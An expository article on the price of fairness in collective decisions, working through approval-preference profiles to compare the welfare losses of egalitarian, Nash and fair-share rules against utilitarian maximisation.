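# The welfare cost of fairness in collective decisions: how egalitarian, Nash and other fair rules compare with utilitarian welfare maximisation

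## Shared outcomes and the ratio that measures lost welfare

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group turns its members' preferences into a decision. Some decisions apply to everyone at once, such as which evenings a chess club meets or how a city divides its budget between a library, a sports centre and a concert hall. The utilitarian rule picks the outcome with the highest total satisfaction, but it can leave a minority with nothing. Rules that protect everyone usually give up some of that total. The price of fairness is this loss as a fraction of the highest total the group could have reached.

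Suppose the chess club has ten members. Six can come only on Tuesdays and four only on Thursdays. Always meeting on Tuesday gives the highest possible attendance, six people a week, but the four Thursday members never play. Each week the club moves to Thursday, it loses six attendances and gains four. Economists have proposed several rules for deciding how many weeks to move. The egalitarian rule makes the worst-off member as well off as possible. The Nash rule maximises the product of everyone's utilities. The conditional utilitarian rule gives each member an equal share of the weeks and assigns that share to the most popular evening she can attend.

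Participatory budgeting, in which city residents vote on how to spend public funds, raises the same problem with more money at stake. A common method funds projects in order of votes until the money runs out. As *Streamlining Equal Shares* (2025) points out, 51% of the voters can then control 100% of the budget if they back enough projects to use it up.

### Shared outcomes and private goods

Most of the mathematics of fairness was developed for dividing private goods, such as a cake or an inheritance, where each person receives her own share. The best-known test for such divisions is envy-freeness, which requires that nobody would prefer someone else's share. Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2016), in *Fair Public Decision Making*, explain why this test does not carry over to shared outcomes. For example, Alice likes Italian food, Bob likes Indian, and they are choosing one restaurant. If Alice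 traded places with Bob, she would still be at the same restaurant, so it is unclear what it would mean for her to envy him. A guaranteed minimum level of satisfaction for each person still makes sense, and fairness conditions for shared outcomes usually take that form.

The number of people also matters differently when an outcome is shared. A slice of cake pleases only the person who eats it, while a Tuesday meeting pleases everyone who can come on Tuesdays.

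Private division is nevertheless a special case of the shared problem. Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues (2026), in *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions*, convert one into the other by treating each complete way of handing out the goods as one outcome for the whole group. Two siblings dividing three heirlooms then face 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible outcomes, and each sibling cares only about what she receives. If the Nash rule, say, loses a lot of welfare in an example of private division, the same example therefore shows that it can lose as much with shared outcomes. A guarantee proved only for private goods may fail in the wider setting.

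### Agents, alternatives and the four-voter profile

The members of the group are the *agents*, and $n$ is their number. The outcomes the group could choose are the *alternatives*, and $m$ is their number. The full list of every agent's preferences is a *profile*. Michorzewski, Peters and Skowron (2020), in *Price of Fairness in Budget Division and Probabilistic Social Choice*, compare voting rules on a small profile with four agents and four alternatives, in which a 1 means that the agent likes the alternative:

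| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Supporters | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

This is the four-voter profile. Its first three agents agree on a and on nothing else, and the fourth likes everything except a.

The group can choose a *mixture* of alternatives, which is a list of shares that add up to 1, such as half for a and half for b. Choosing only a is the mixture in which a has a share of 1. Moulin (2024), in *Fair Mixing and participatory democracy*, interprets the shares as probabilities in a lottery, parts of a timetable or parts of a budget. The mathematics is the same for all three, which is one reason the literature has so many names for the subject. Aziz, Lederer and colleagues (2024), in *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes*,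 list the names randomised social choice, fair mixing, portioning and fractional participatory budgeting.

How well a mixture suits a decision depends on how the mixture is interpreted. In *Fair mixing*, Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) consider frequent, low-stakes decisions, where sharing out time or money is a sensible compromise. In a rare, high-stakes decision, the group usually wants one definite outcome, and a lottery is only second best.

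Under *approval preferences*, an agent's utility from a mixture is the total share that goes to alternatives she likes. If half goes to a and half to b, agent 1 has utility 1, because she likes both, and each of the other three has utility 1/2. Utility runs from 0 to 1, and in the chess club it is the fraction of meetings a member can attend. The usual assumption is that every agent likes at least one alternative, since an agent who likes none has utility 0 whatever the group does.

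Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong (2005) set up this model in *Collective choice under dichotomous preferences*, where "dichotomous" means that each agent sorts the alternatives into good and bad. In their 2003 working paper, they had already interpreted a mixture as either a lottery or a division of time. Sorting alternatives this way makes the ballots easy to fill in and the mathematics tractable, but an agent cannot report that she likes *a* slightly and *b* a lot, or that a new library is worth more to her if the sports centre next door opens too. Some later work keeps the mixtures but gives each agent a numerical value for each alternative. Her utility is then the average of those values, weighted by the shares.

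### Utilitarian welfare and Pareto efficiency

*Utilitarian welfare* is the sum of all agents' utilities. With approval preferences it has a simple formula. Each bit of share that goes to an alternative adds the same amount to the utility of every agent who likes it, so

$$W(x) = \sum_a x_a s_a,$$

where $x_a$ is the share of alternative a and $s_a$ is the number of agents who like it. Welfare is thus a weighted average of the numbers of supporters. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so the highest possible welfare equals the number of supporters of the most popular alternative, and the utilitarian rule gives that alternative everything. Where two or more tie for the lead, any split between them has the same total.

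In the four-voter profile, total welfare is $3x_a + 2(1 - x_a) = 2 + x_a$, so it depends only on a's share and not on how b, c and d divide the rest. The utilitarian rule therefore gives everything to a, for a welfare of 3. Agents 1, 2 and 3 have utility 1 and agent 4 has utility 0. The size of the lead doesn't matter. If a thousand agents split 501 to 499 between two alternatives, the 499 would get nothing.

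Economists often use a weaker test, *Pareto efficiency*. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Moulin's slides use a profile with five agents to show how a mixture can fail it:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
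| Agent 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Everyone who likes e also likes d, and agent 1 likes d but not e, so money spent on e would be better spent on d. The mixture of b and c is not Pareto efficient either, although each is efficient alone. An even split between b and c gives agents 2, 3, 4 and 5 utility 1/2 and agent 1 utility 0. An even split between a and d gives all five agents 1/2, so agent 1 gains and nobody loses. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin report that with at most four agents, or at most three alternatives, a mixture is always efficient if each of its alternatives is efficient alone.

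The utilitarian rule always selects a Pareto efficient outcome, because a change that helped someone and hurt nobody would raise the total. But a Pareto efficient outcome need not maximise welfare. In the four-voter profile every mixture is Pareto efficient, even one that gives nothing to a. Suppose a change to some mixture hurts nobody. Agent 4's utility is $1 - x_a$, so a's share cannot rise. The other three agents' utilities add up to $1 + 2x_a$, so a's share cannot fall either. With a's share fixed, reducing the share of b, c or d would hurt one of those three agents. None of these shares can fall, so none can rise, and the mixture cannot change. Pareto efficiency therefore gives no reason to prefer a welfare of 3 to a welfare of 2.

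The gap can be far larger. If 99 agents like only a and one agent likes only b, spending everything on b is Pareto efficient, since any change would hurt that one agent. Total welfare is then 1, when it could be 99. In *The efficiency of fair division*, Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2012) give this weakness of Pareto efficiency as a reason to measure the loss in total utility directly.

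### The welfare ratio and the price of fairness

The *welfare ratio* of an outcome is its utilitarian welfare divided by the highest utilitarian welfare possible on the same profile. A ratio of 1 means no welfare is lost. In the four-voter profile the ratio is $(2 + x_a)/3$, so no rule can have a ratio below 2/3 on this profile. The *price of fairness* is 1 minus the ratio.

The term "price of fairness" comes from Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), *The Price of Fairness*, whose main example was air traffic. When bad weather forces the American aviation authority to redo a day's flight schedule, it could choose the schedule with the smallest total cost of delay, and researchers had worked out how to find it. Delays accounted for about 10 billion dollars of airlines' operating costs in the year to September 2008. But most of the proposals were not implemented, because some airlines would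 have done worse than under existing practice. The paper defined the price of fairness as the relative reduction in the sum of utilities under a fair solution, compared with the maximum.

Caragiannis and colleagues arrived at the idea independently in a 2009 conference paper, but inverted the ratio. They define the price as the highest possible total welfare divided by the highest total welfare of any fair allocation. For two people dividing a cake, they proved a price of $8 - 4\sqrt{3}$, about 1.072, if each must get at least half of the cake by her own valuation. This corresponds to a welfare ratio of 0.933, or a loss of 6.7%.

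Bertsimas and colleagues also measure the welfare loss from a rule, which picks a particular outcome, whereas Caragiannis and colleagues measure the loss from a requirement, which many outcomes may satisfy, and use the one with the highest welfare. A low price for a requirement therefore means that some fair outcome has high welfare, but a particular fair rule may pick a different one. *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (2019) adds a "strong" price, which uses the fair outcome with the lowest welfare. Researchers can also measure the loss in something other than the sum of utilities, such as the utility of the worst-off agent, though *Egalitarian Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (2024) notes that the sum is the usual choice.

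### The two-camp profile

The chess club is an instance of a profile simple enough to solve completely. A share $p$ of the agents, more than half, like only a, and the rest like only b. If a gets share $x$, average utility is $px + (1-p)(1-x)$. The highest possible average is $p$, at $x = 1$, where the smaller camp has nothing. Dividing one by the other and subtracting from 1 gives

$$\text{price of fairness} = (1 - x)\cdot\frac{2p - 1}{p}.$$

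The first factor is the share the smaller camp receives. The second is the fraction of welfare lost per unit of that share, which depends only on the sizes of the camps. In the club, $p$ is 0.6 and the second factor is 1/3. Michorzewski and colleagues discuss a profile with the same proportions, six agents against four, and suggest that a split of 60% to 40% seems more appropriate than giving everything to a. By the formula, that split loses 0.4 × 1/3, or about 13% of welfare.

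With camps of 51% and 49%, the second factor is only 0.04. Giving the entire budget to the smaller camp would reduce welfare by less than 4%, although it would move 49% of the agents from utility 0 to utility 1 and 51% the other way. With camps of 90% and 10%, the second factor is 0.89, so any budget moved to the small camp produces 89% less welfare than it would in the large one. A fair rule therefore loses a lot of welfare in the two-camp profile only when it gives a large share of the budget to a camp much smaller than the other.

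### Worst case, average and the lowest ratio in a sample

A rule has one welfare ratio for each profile, and three figures commonly summarise these ratios. The *worst-case ratio* is the lowest over all profiles, usually for a fixed number of agents or alternatives. It may be a limit that profiles approach but never reach. The *average ratio* is the mean over profiles drawn from a stated random model. The third figure is the lowest ratio in a finite random sample, which is easily mistaken for the worst case.

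A crude rule that ignores the ballots and always splits the budget evenly between two alternatives shows how much the worst-case ratio, the average ratio and the lowest ratio in a sample can differ. Twenty agents each toss a coin to decide whether they like only a or only b. The rule's welfare is always 10 and the best possible is the size of the larger camp, so the ratio is 10 divided by that size. The worst case is 0.5, when all twenty agents agree and half the budget goes to an alternative nobody likes. The average is 0.86. The lowest ratio in a sample of 500 profiles will most likely be 0.59, from a split of 17 to 3, because all twenty agents agree only about once in 524,000 draws.

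The gap between the lowest sampled ratio and the worst-case ratio widens as the numbers of agents and alternatives grow. Michorzewski and colleagues drew 500 profiles with 1,000 agents and 50 alternatives from a form of *impartial culture*, a random model in which agents' likes are independent and no alternative has an advantage. The egalitarian rule had an average ratio of 0.95 and a lowest ratio of 0.92, which their table labels "worst". By their own theorem, the rule's worst-case ratio for 50 alternatives is 1/50, or 0.02. Both figures are right, because the profiles behind the theorem have one huge group of identical agents and a few others with a favourite each, a pattern that independent random likes almost never produce. The lowest ratio in a sample shows only that a rule's worst case is at least that bad.

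## Guarantees of a fair share and the loss they force

Proving a worst-case ratio requires an exact statement of what a fair rule guarantees. For shared outcomes, the usual guarantees all start from the idea that each of the $n$ agents is entitled to $1/n$ of the decision. In the ten-member chess club, each member is entitled to a tenth of the weeks.

### From individual fair share to the core

*Individual fair share* requires that every agent have utility of at least $1/n$. A group can always achieve this by picking one liked alternative for each agent and giving it $1/n$ of the budget. But the guarantee does not grow with the number of agents who like the same alternative. Suppose again that a thousand agents split 501 to 499 between two alternatives. Giving the smaller camp's alternative a thousandth of the budget is enough to satisfy individual fair share, because each of the 499 then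 has utility 1/1000.

*Unanimous fair share* strengthens the guarantee for agents with identical preferences. If $s$ agents like exactly the same alternatives, each must have utility of at least $s/n$. The 499 must now get 49.9% of the budget and the 501 must get 50.1%, so only one mixture is left. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong introduced both guarantees in their 2005 paper. The weakness of unanimous fair share is that an agent with even slightly different tastes no longer counts as part of the group. Aziz and colleagues note in *Fair mixing* that large groups rarely agree on everything, so in practice it mainly protects small ones.

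*Group fair share* applies to every group, whatever its members like. For any $s$ agents, the alternatives that at least one of them likes must together receive at least $s/n$ of the budget. Equivalently, the mixture can be produced by giving each agent $1/n$ of the budget to spend on alternatives she likes, in any proportions. Any mixture produced this way has group fair share, because $s$ agents together spend $s/n$ on alternatives they like. The converse follows from the max-flow min-cut theorem, a standard result about when given supplies can meet given demands. Michorzewski and colleagues list the spending condition separately, as "implementability", but it is equivalent to group fair share.

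A mixture can satisfy group fair share and still spend a group's money on the wrong alternatives. In the four-voter profile, agents 1, 2 and 3 all like a, and each also likes a different one of b, c and d. Suppose a gets nothing and b, c and d get a third each. The whole budget then goes to alternatives that agents 1, 2 and 3 like, and the mixture satisfies group fair share. Yet each of the three has utility of only 1/3. Together they own 3/4 of the budget, and if they had spent it on a, each would have had utility 3/4.

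Two stronger guarantees exclude that mixture. *Average fair share* requires any $s$ agents who all like some alternative to have an average utility of at least $s/n$, which is what they would have if they pooled their shares on that alternative. In the four-voter profile, the first three agents have a total utility of $1 + 2x_a$, which must be at least 9/4, so $a$ must get at least 5/8. Agent 4 needs at least 1/4, so $a$ can get at most 3/4. Average fair share therefore keeps welfare on this profile between 87.5% and 91.7% of the best possible, whereas group fair share allows it to fall to 66.7%.

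The *core* comes from cooperative game theory. A mixture is in the core if no group of $s$ agents could spend its $s/n$ share of the budget so that this share alone would leave some member better off and none worse off than under the mixture. Every core mixture is Pareto efficient, because the condition also applies to the group of all agents, whose share is the whole budget.

### Which guarantees imply which

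Unanimous fair share implies individual fair share, because a single agent is a group with identical preferences. Group fair share and average fair share each imply unanimous fair share, because in a group of identical agents the average utility, each member's utility and the total share of the alternatives they like are all equal. The core implies group fair share. If the alternatives liked by a group's members received less than $s/n$ in total, the group could copy the existing spending on those alternatives and spread the leftover across all of them, and every member would gain.

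Average fair share does not imply the core. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin separate the two with this profile:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A mixture that puts 0.35 on a, 0.35 on b and 0.30 on c gives the four agents utilities of 0.35, 0.70, 0.35 and 0.30. The only pairs with a common alternative are agents 1 and 2 and agents 2 and 3. Each pair averages 0.525, above the required 0.5, and every single agent has more than the required 0.25, so the mixture has average fair share. It is not in the core, because agents 1, 2 and 3 together own 0.75 of the budget and would all gain by splitting it evenly between a and b, which would give them 0.375, 0.75 and 0.375.

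The same mixture also violates group fair share, since the alternatives that agents 1, 2 and 3 like receive 0.70, less than the required 0.75. Michorzewski and colleagues write that average fair share implies group fair share, and *Price of Fairness in Budget Division for Egalitarian Social Welfare* (Tang, Wang and Zhang, 2020) repeats the claim. This profile is a counterexample. The theorems below do not depend on the claim, because they use average fair share directly.

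A mixture in the core can also violate average fair share. Suppose five agents like {a, b, c}, {a}, {b, d}, {c, d} and {d} respectively. The mixture that gives 0.2 to a, 0.15 each to b and c, and 0.5 to d is in the core. Agents 1 and 2 both like a, so average fair share requires their average utility to be at least 0.4, but their utilities are 0.5 and 0.2, which average 0.35. The only mixture that satisfies average fair share in this profile gives 0.4 to a and 0.6 to d.

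Each of these two guarantees approximately implies the other, though. In their paper on simple payment schemes, Aziz and colleagues prove that a core mixture gives any group with a common alternative at least half the average utility that average fair share requires. If a mixture satisfies average fair share, no group could use its own part of the budget to multiply every member's utility by more than $1 + \ln n$, which is about 5.6 for a hundred agents. A mixture with all five guarantees always exists, because the Nash rule selects one.

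### The most that a fair rule can promise

Michorzewski and colleagues proved that even individual fair share, the weakest of the five, can force the loss of most of the welfare when there are many alternatives. For ten alternatives, their profile has 12 agents. Three like only the first alternative, and the other nine each like a single alternative that nobody else likes.

The best possible welfare is 3, from spending everything on the first alternative. Individual fair share requires at least 1/12 for each of the nine private alternatives, or 3/4 of the budget in all. This leaves at most 1/4 for the first alternative. Welfare is therefore at most

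$$3 \times \tfrac{1}{4} + 9 \times \tfrac{1}{12} = 1.5,$$

and the welfare ratio is at most 0.5. No rule with individual fair share can do better on this profile, however it chooses among the fair mixtures.

The general version has $k$ agents who like only the first alternative and $k^2$ agents with a private alternative each, so $n = k(k+1)$. The private alternatives must receive at least $k^2/n = k/(k+1)$ of the budget, and the first alternative gets at most $1/(k+1)$. The $k$ agents in the large group then have a total utility of at most $k/(k+1)$, and the isolated agents add another $k/(k+1)$. The best possible welfare is $k$, so the ratio is at most

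$$\frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{2k}{k+1} = \frac{2}{k+1}.$$

For any number of alternatives $m \ge 2$, we can take the largest $k$ with $k^2 + 1 \le m$ and give the spare alternatives no supporters. Then $m \le (k+1)^2$, so $k + 1 \ge \sqrt{m}$ and the ratio is at most $2/\sqrt{m}$. With 100 alternatives, a rule with individual fair share cannot guarantee more than a fifth of the best welfare.

### The floor that average fair share provides

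Stronger guarantees exclude more mixtures, which can increase the welfare loss. But average fair share also requires any group with a common alternative to do well, and the largest such group supports the most popular alternative. Michorzewski and colleagues used this to derive a lower limit on total welfare for every mixture with average fair share.

Start with the alternative that has the most supporters, and let $a_1$ be their number. By average fair share, their average utility is at least $a_1/n$, so their total utility is at least $a_1^2/n$. Set these agents aside. Among the remaining agents, find the alternative with the most supporters, and let $a_2$ be the number of those. They too like an alternative in common, so their total utility is at least $a_2^2/n$. Continue until no agents are left. Each agent is in exactly one group, so the group sizes add up to $n$ and the totals add up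 to a lower limit on welfare. The best possible welfare is $a_1$. Hence

$$\text{welfare ratio} \ \ge\ \frac{a_1^2 + a_2^2 + \cdots}{a_1\,(a_1 + a_2 + \cdots)}.$$

What remains is to find the group sizes that make the right-hand side smallest. Let $s$ be the combined size of all the later groups divided by $a_1$. There are at most $m - 1$ later groups, and for a given combined size their squares add up to the least when they are all equal (this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). Dividing the top and bottom by $a_1^2$ gives

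$$\text{welfare ratio} \ \ge\ \frac{1 + s^2/(m-1)}{1 + s}.$$

The right-hand side is 1 at $s = 0$, when a single group contains everyone, and 1 again at $s = m - 1$, when all the groups are the same size. Between these values it dips. Setting the derivative to zero gives $s^2 + 2s = m - 1$, or $s = \sqrt{m} - 1$. At that point $s^2/(m-1)$ equals $(\sqrt{m}-1)/(\sqrt{m}+1)$, so the numerator is $2\sqrt{m}/(\sqrt{m}+1)$ and the denominator is $\sqrt{m}$. The minimum is therefore

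$$\frac{2}{1 + \sqrt{m}}.$$

Michorzewski and colleagues round this down to $2/\sqrt{m} - 2/m$, which for ten alternatives is 0.43 instead of 0.48.

The calculation also gives the worst profile, in which the later groups are all the same size and the largest group is $\sqrt{m} + 1$ times as big as each of them. With four alternatives, three agents like only a, and b, c and d have one supporter each. Individual fair share then gives each of b, c and d at least 1/6 of the budget, which leaves at most half for a. Welfare is at most 3 × 1/2 + 3 × 1/6 = 2, against a maximum of 3, and the ratio of 2/3 equals the lower bound for four alternatives. The bound is reached in the same way whenever $m$ is a perfect square, so $2/(1+\sqrt{m})$ is then the best welfare ratio that any rule with individual fair share can guarantee.

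For other values of $m$, the match is nearly exact. In the ten-alternative profile, adding a fourth supporter to the first alternative lowers the highest fair ratio from 0.5 to 25/52 (about 0.4808), just above the floor of 0.4805. The table's second column gives the simple ceiling $2/\sqrt{m}$. The third gives the highest ratio that individual fair share allows when the large group has about $\sqrt{m}+1$ agents and everyone else is isolated.

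| Alternatives | $2/\sqrt{m}$ | Highest fair ratio on that profile | Floor from average fair share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | above 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The simple ceiling is uninformative for four or fewer alternatives, where it is 1 or more, but for large $m$ it is close to the exact value. In the worst case, requiring average fair share therefore loses essentially no more welfare than requiring individual fair share. Accordingly, Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, describe the welfare guarantee of the Nash rule, which has average fair share, as almost optimal among fair rules.

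The two-camp profile also provides a check on the first row of the table. Unanimous fair share gives each camp its proportional share of the budget, so the price of fairness is $(1-p)(2p-1)/p$, where $p$ is the larger camp's share of the agents. This is greatest at $p = 1/\sqrt{2}$, about 71%, where the loss is 17.2% and the ratio is 0.83. A 5 to 2 split among seven agents comes very close to this maximum loss.

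If a rule guarantees only a fraction of average fair share, the floor is multiplied by that fraction. For example, if every group with a common alternative gets at least half the average utility it is due, each step of the proof holds with half the total, and the floor is $1/(1+\sqrt{m})$.

### The weaker floor from the core

The core guarantees slightly more than that half. Suppose $s$ agents like an alternative in common. If all of them had utility below $s/n$, they could spend their own $s/n$ of the budget on that alternative and all gain. In a core mixture, at least one of them therefore has utility of $s/n$ or more. Set her aside and repeat the argument with the remaining $s - 1$ agents, one of whom must have at least $(s-1)/n$, and so on down to the last. Their total utility is at least

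$$\frac{s + (s-1) + \cdots + 1}{n} = \frac{s(s+1)}{2n},$$

which is just over half of the $s^2/n$ that average fair share requires. The rest of the earlier proof is unchanged, so every core mixture has a welfare ratio above $1/(1+\sqrt{m})$. For ten alternatives that is 0.24, and for a hundred it is 0.09. Michorzewski and colleagues give the slightly lower figure $1/\sqrt{m} - 1/m$.

This lower floor matters only for a rule that might pick any core mixture. For every profile, the Nash rule's mixture is in the core and has average fair share, and its ratio is at least $2/(1+\sqrt{m})$. The proof does not show that any core mixture has a ratio as low as half that bound.

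Group fair share provides no comparable floor. Tang and colleagues construct a profile in which all $n$ agents like one common alternative and each also likes a private alternative that nobody else likes. Splitting the budget evenly over the private alternatives satisfies group fair share and gives every agent utility $1/n$, whereas spending everything on the common alternative would give every agent utility 1. With a hundred agents, the even split loses 99% of the welfare, although fairness did not require any loss. A rule therefore needs some property beyond group fair share to guarantee high welfare.

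The finding that stronger guarantees lose no more welfare also depends on measuring welfare by the sum of utilities. Tang and colleagues measure it by the utility of the worst-off agent instead. Suppose nine agents like only a and one likes only b. An even split gives everyone utility 1/2, the best possible for the worst-off agent, and it satisfies individual fair share. Unanimous fair share requires a 90% to 10% split, which leaves the lone agent with 0.1, a fifth of what the even split gives her. By this measure individual fair share never forces a loss, while each of the stronger guarantees can reduce the worst-off agent's utility to $2/n$ of the best possible. Under the sum of utilities, the 90% to 10% split does better, reaching 0.91 of the maximum compared with 0.56 for the even split.

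### Agents with one acceptable alternative

In the hard profiles every agent likes exactly one alternative, and Michorzewski and colleagues attribute the loss to these inflexible agents. In the 12-agent profile, the nine isolated agents own three quarters of the budget. Money spent on any of their alternatives pleases one person, but it would please three if spent on the first alternative.

The loss is greatest when the group with a shared favourite is of middling size. Suppose 99 agents each like only their own private alternative, and a further group likes only the hundredth. If that group has two members, the highest ratio of welfare under a fair rule to maximum welfare is 0.51, because there is little welfare to lose. If it has 99 members, the ratio is again 0.51, because the group owns half of the budget. With 11 members the ratio is 0.18, because the group is large enough for the utilitarian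 rule to achieve a lot but owns only a tenth of the budget.

Overlap between agents' preferences reduces the loss. In the 12-agent profile, if three of the nine isolated agents also like the first alternative, the budget no longer has to include anything for their private alternatives, and the highest fair ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.58. With six such agents it is 0.78, and with all nine it is 1. A fair division also loses nothing if the nine instead form three groups of three, each with one alternative in common, because all four alternatives then have three supporters and every way of dividing the budget among them has a welfare of 3.

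## The egalitarian rule

The egalitarian rule makes the worst-off agent as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. It satisfies individual fair share, because some mixture always gives every agent at least $1/n$ and the rule maximises the lowest utility. It satisfies none of the stronger guarantees, so the welfare floor from average fair share does not apply. In the worst case it loses much more welfare than the Nash rule.

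### Raising the lowest utility, then the next

The rule first finds the highest utility that all agents can reach at once. Some agents cannot rise above this level unless another agent falls below it, so the rule fixes their utilities there. Among the mixtures that remain, it finds the highest level that all the other agents can reach at once and fixes the utilities of those who are stuck at it. It repeats this step until every agent's utility is fixed.

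In the four-voter profile, agent 4 has utility $1 - x_a$, and the other three have an average utility of $(1 + 2x_a)/3$. The lowest utility cannot exceed either figure. As a's share grows, the first falls and the second rises, and they are equal at $x_a = 2/5$, so the lowest utility is at most 0.6. The rule achieves this by giving 40% to a and 20% each to b, c and d, which gives every agent 0.6. Total welfare is 2.4 out of a possible 3, a ratio of 0.80, while average fair share requires at least 0.875 in this profile.

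All four agents are fixed at 0.6 after the first stage, so the procedure ends there. A second stage is needed when agent 1 likes only a, agent 2 likes b and c, agent 3 likes a and b, and agent 4 likes a and c. The utilities of agents 1 and 2 add up to 1, so the lowest utility is at most 1/2. Giving half to a achieves this however the other half is split between b and c. Agents 3 and 4 then have utilities $1/2 + x_b$ and $1/2 + x_c$, and the second stage maximises the lower of these by giving b and c a quarter each.

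The later stages also rule out Pareto-inefficient mixtures. If agent 4 leaves, a mixture of half a and half c gives each of the three remaining agents a utility of 1/2. A mixture of half a and half b has the same lowest utility but gives agent 3 a utility of 1. A rule that maximised only the lowest utility could choose either mixture, even though the one with c is not Pareto efficient.

Aziz and colleagues note in *Fair mixing* that a computer can find the outcome by solving at most $n + 1$ linear programs (a standard type of optimisation problem), each with one variable per alternative. This is practical when the alternatives are few enough to list. When there are too many, *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (2024) gives a general method for converting any procedure that maximises total utility into one that finds the egalitarian lottery. If the original procedure is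 only accurate to within some factor, the lottery is accurate to within the same factor.

In the two-camp profile, the rule gives each camp half of the budget whatever their sizes. Average utility is then 1/2. The highest possible average is the larger camp's share of the members, $p$, so the welfare ratio is $1/(2p)$. For the chess club, with six members against four, the ratio is 0.83, a welfare loss of 17%. Splitting the budget 60% to 40% would lose 13%. With camps of 90% and 10%, the ratio under the egalitarian rule is 0.56, and it falls towards 1/2 as the larger camp approaches the whole group.

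### Why numbers do not matter

Adding a copy of an existing agent never changes the egalitarian outcome. The copy has the same utility as the original under every mixture, so all agents can still reach any level they could all reach before. The same agents get stuck at each stage, and the copy gets stuck at the same stage as the original. The outcome therefore depends only on which ballots are cast, not on how many agents cast each one.

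Suppose there are three camps of 60, 39 and 1 agents, and each camp likes a different alternative. The egalitarian rule gives each camp a third of the budget regardless of its size, and the welfare ratio is 0.56.

A group can gain influence when its members disagree with each other. In the chess club, the six Tuesday members get half of the weeks when the other four all want Thursday. If those four wanted four different evenings, Tuesday would get only a fifth of the weeks, and the welfare ratio would drop from 0.83 to 0.33.

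This can make most votes in a large electorate irrelevant. Once each alternative has at least one agent who likes only that alternative, the rule must split the budget evenly, because any other mixture would give one of those agents less than $1/m$. Further ballots then cannot change the mixture.

### The worst case for a given number of alternatives

An even split among the $m$ alternatives gives every agent utility of at least $1/m$, since each likes at least one of them. The egalitarian rule maximises the lowest utility, so it also gives every agent at least $1/m$, and total welfare is at least $n/m$. The best possible welfare is at most $n$, so the welfare ratio is at least $1/m$.

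Michorzewski and colleagues show that the ratio can come as close to $1/m$ as one likes. In their profile, $k$ agents like only the first alternative, and each of the other $m - 1$ alternatives has one supporter, who likes nothing else. The rule splits the budget evenly, so all $k + m - 1$ agents have utility $1/m$. The best possible welfare is $k$, and the ratio is

$$\frac{k + m - 1}{mk} = \frac{1}{m} + \frac{m-1}{mk}.$$

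The second term shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows. With ten alternatives, the ratio is 0.11 for a crowd of 91 and 0.101 for a crowd of 991. It never reaches exactly 0.1, because a ratio of $1/m$ would require an alternative that every agent likes, and the rule would then give everyone utility 1.

With a hundred alternatives, the limit for the egalitarian rule is 0.01 of the maximum utilitarian welfare, whereas the Nash rule always keeps at least 0.18. The egalitarian rule loses more because it gives a large group no more than it gives a single isolated agent.

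### The worst case for a given number of agents

When there are few agents, the welfare ratio has another lower limit. Suppose the most popular alternative has $s$ supporters. Give it a share of $1/(n - s + 1)$, and give the same share to one liked alternative for each of the $n - s$ other agents. Everyone then has at least $1/(n-s+1)$, so the egalitarian rule also gives everyone at least that much. The best possible welfare is $s$, and hence

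$$\text{welfare ratio} \ \ge\ \frac{n}{s\,(n - s + 1)}.$$

The two factors in the denominator add up to $n + 1$, so their product is largest when they are equal, at $(n+1)^2/4$. The ratio is therefore at least

$$\frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}.$$

Bertsimas and colleagues proved this bound for a much wider class of problems, including those where agents value alternatives to different degrees. The table compares the bound with the lowest ratio possible under approval preferences, found by choosing the whole number $s$ that minimises the first formula.

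| Agents | General bound | Worst case with approval preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

With an odd number of agents, approval preferences reach the general bound. For three agents, the worst profile has two who like only a and one who likes only b. The rule splits the budget equally between a and b, for a welfare of 1.5 out of a possible 2. With an even number, $s$ cannot equal $(n+1)/2$, and the worst case is $4/(n+2)$, slightly above the general bound. Two agents with approval preferences lose nothing, because either they like a common alternative and both get utility 1, or they have none in common and their total cannot exceed 1.

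With graded utilities, the egalitarian rule can reduce total utility when there are two agents. Suppose agent 1 values a at 1 and b at 0, while agent 2 values a at 1/2 and b at 1. Spending the whole budget on a gives the highest total utility, 1.5. The egalitarian rule spends two thirds of the budget on a and the rest on b, which gives each agent a utility of 2/3. The total is then 4/3, about 89% of the maximum.

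### How the two bounds fit together

The bounds $1/m$ and $4n/(n+1)^2$ are both tight, although one ignores the number of agents and the other ignores the number of alternatives. Each has to hold for every value of the number it ignores. The profile with one crowd and $m - 1$ isolated agents produces both. Its welfare ratio, written in terms of $n$ and $m$, is

$$\frac{n}{m\,(n - m + 1)}.$$

If $m$ is fixed and $n$ grows, this ratio falls towards $1/m$. If $n$ is fixed and odd, the ratio is lowest at $m = (n+1)/2$, where it equals $4n/(n+1)^2$. For example, with 19 agents and ten alternatives the ratio is 0.19, which is the lowest possible for 19 agents but nearly twice the limit of 0.1 for ten alternatives as the number of agents grows.

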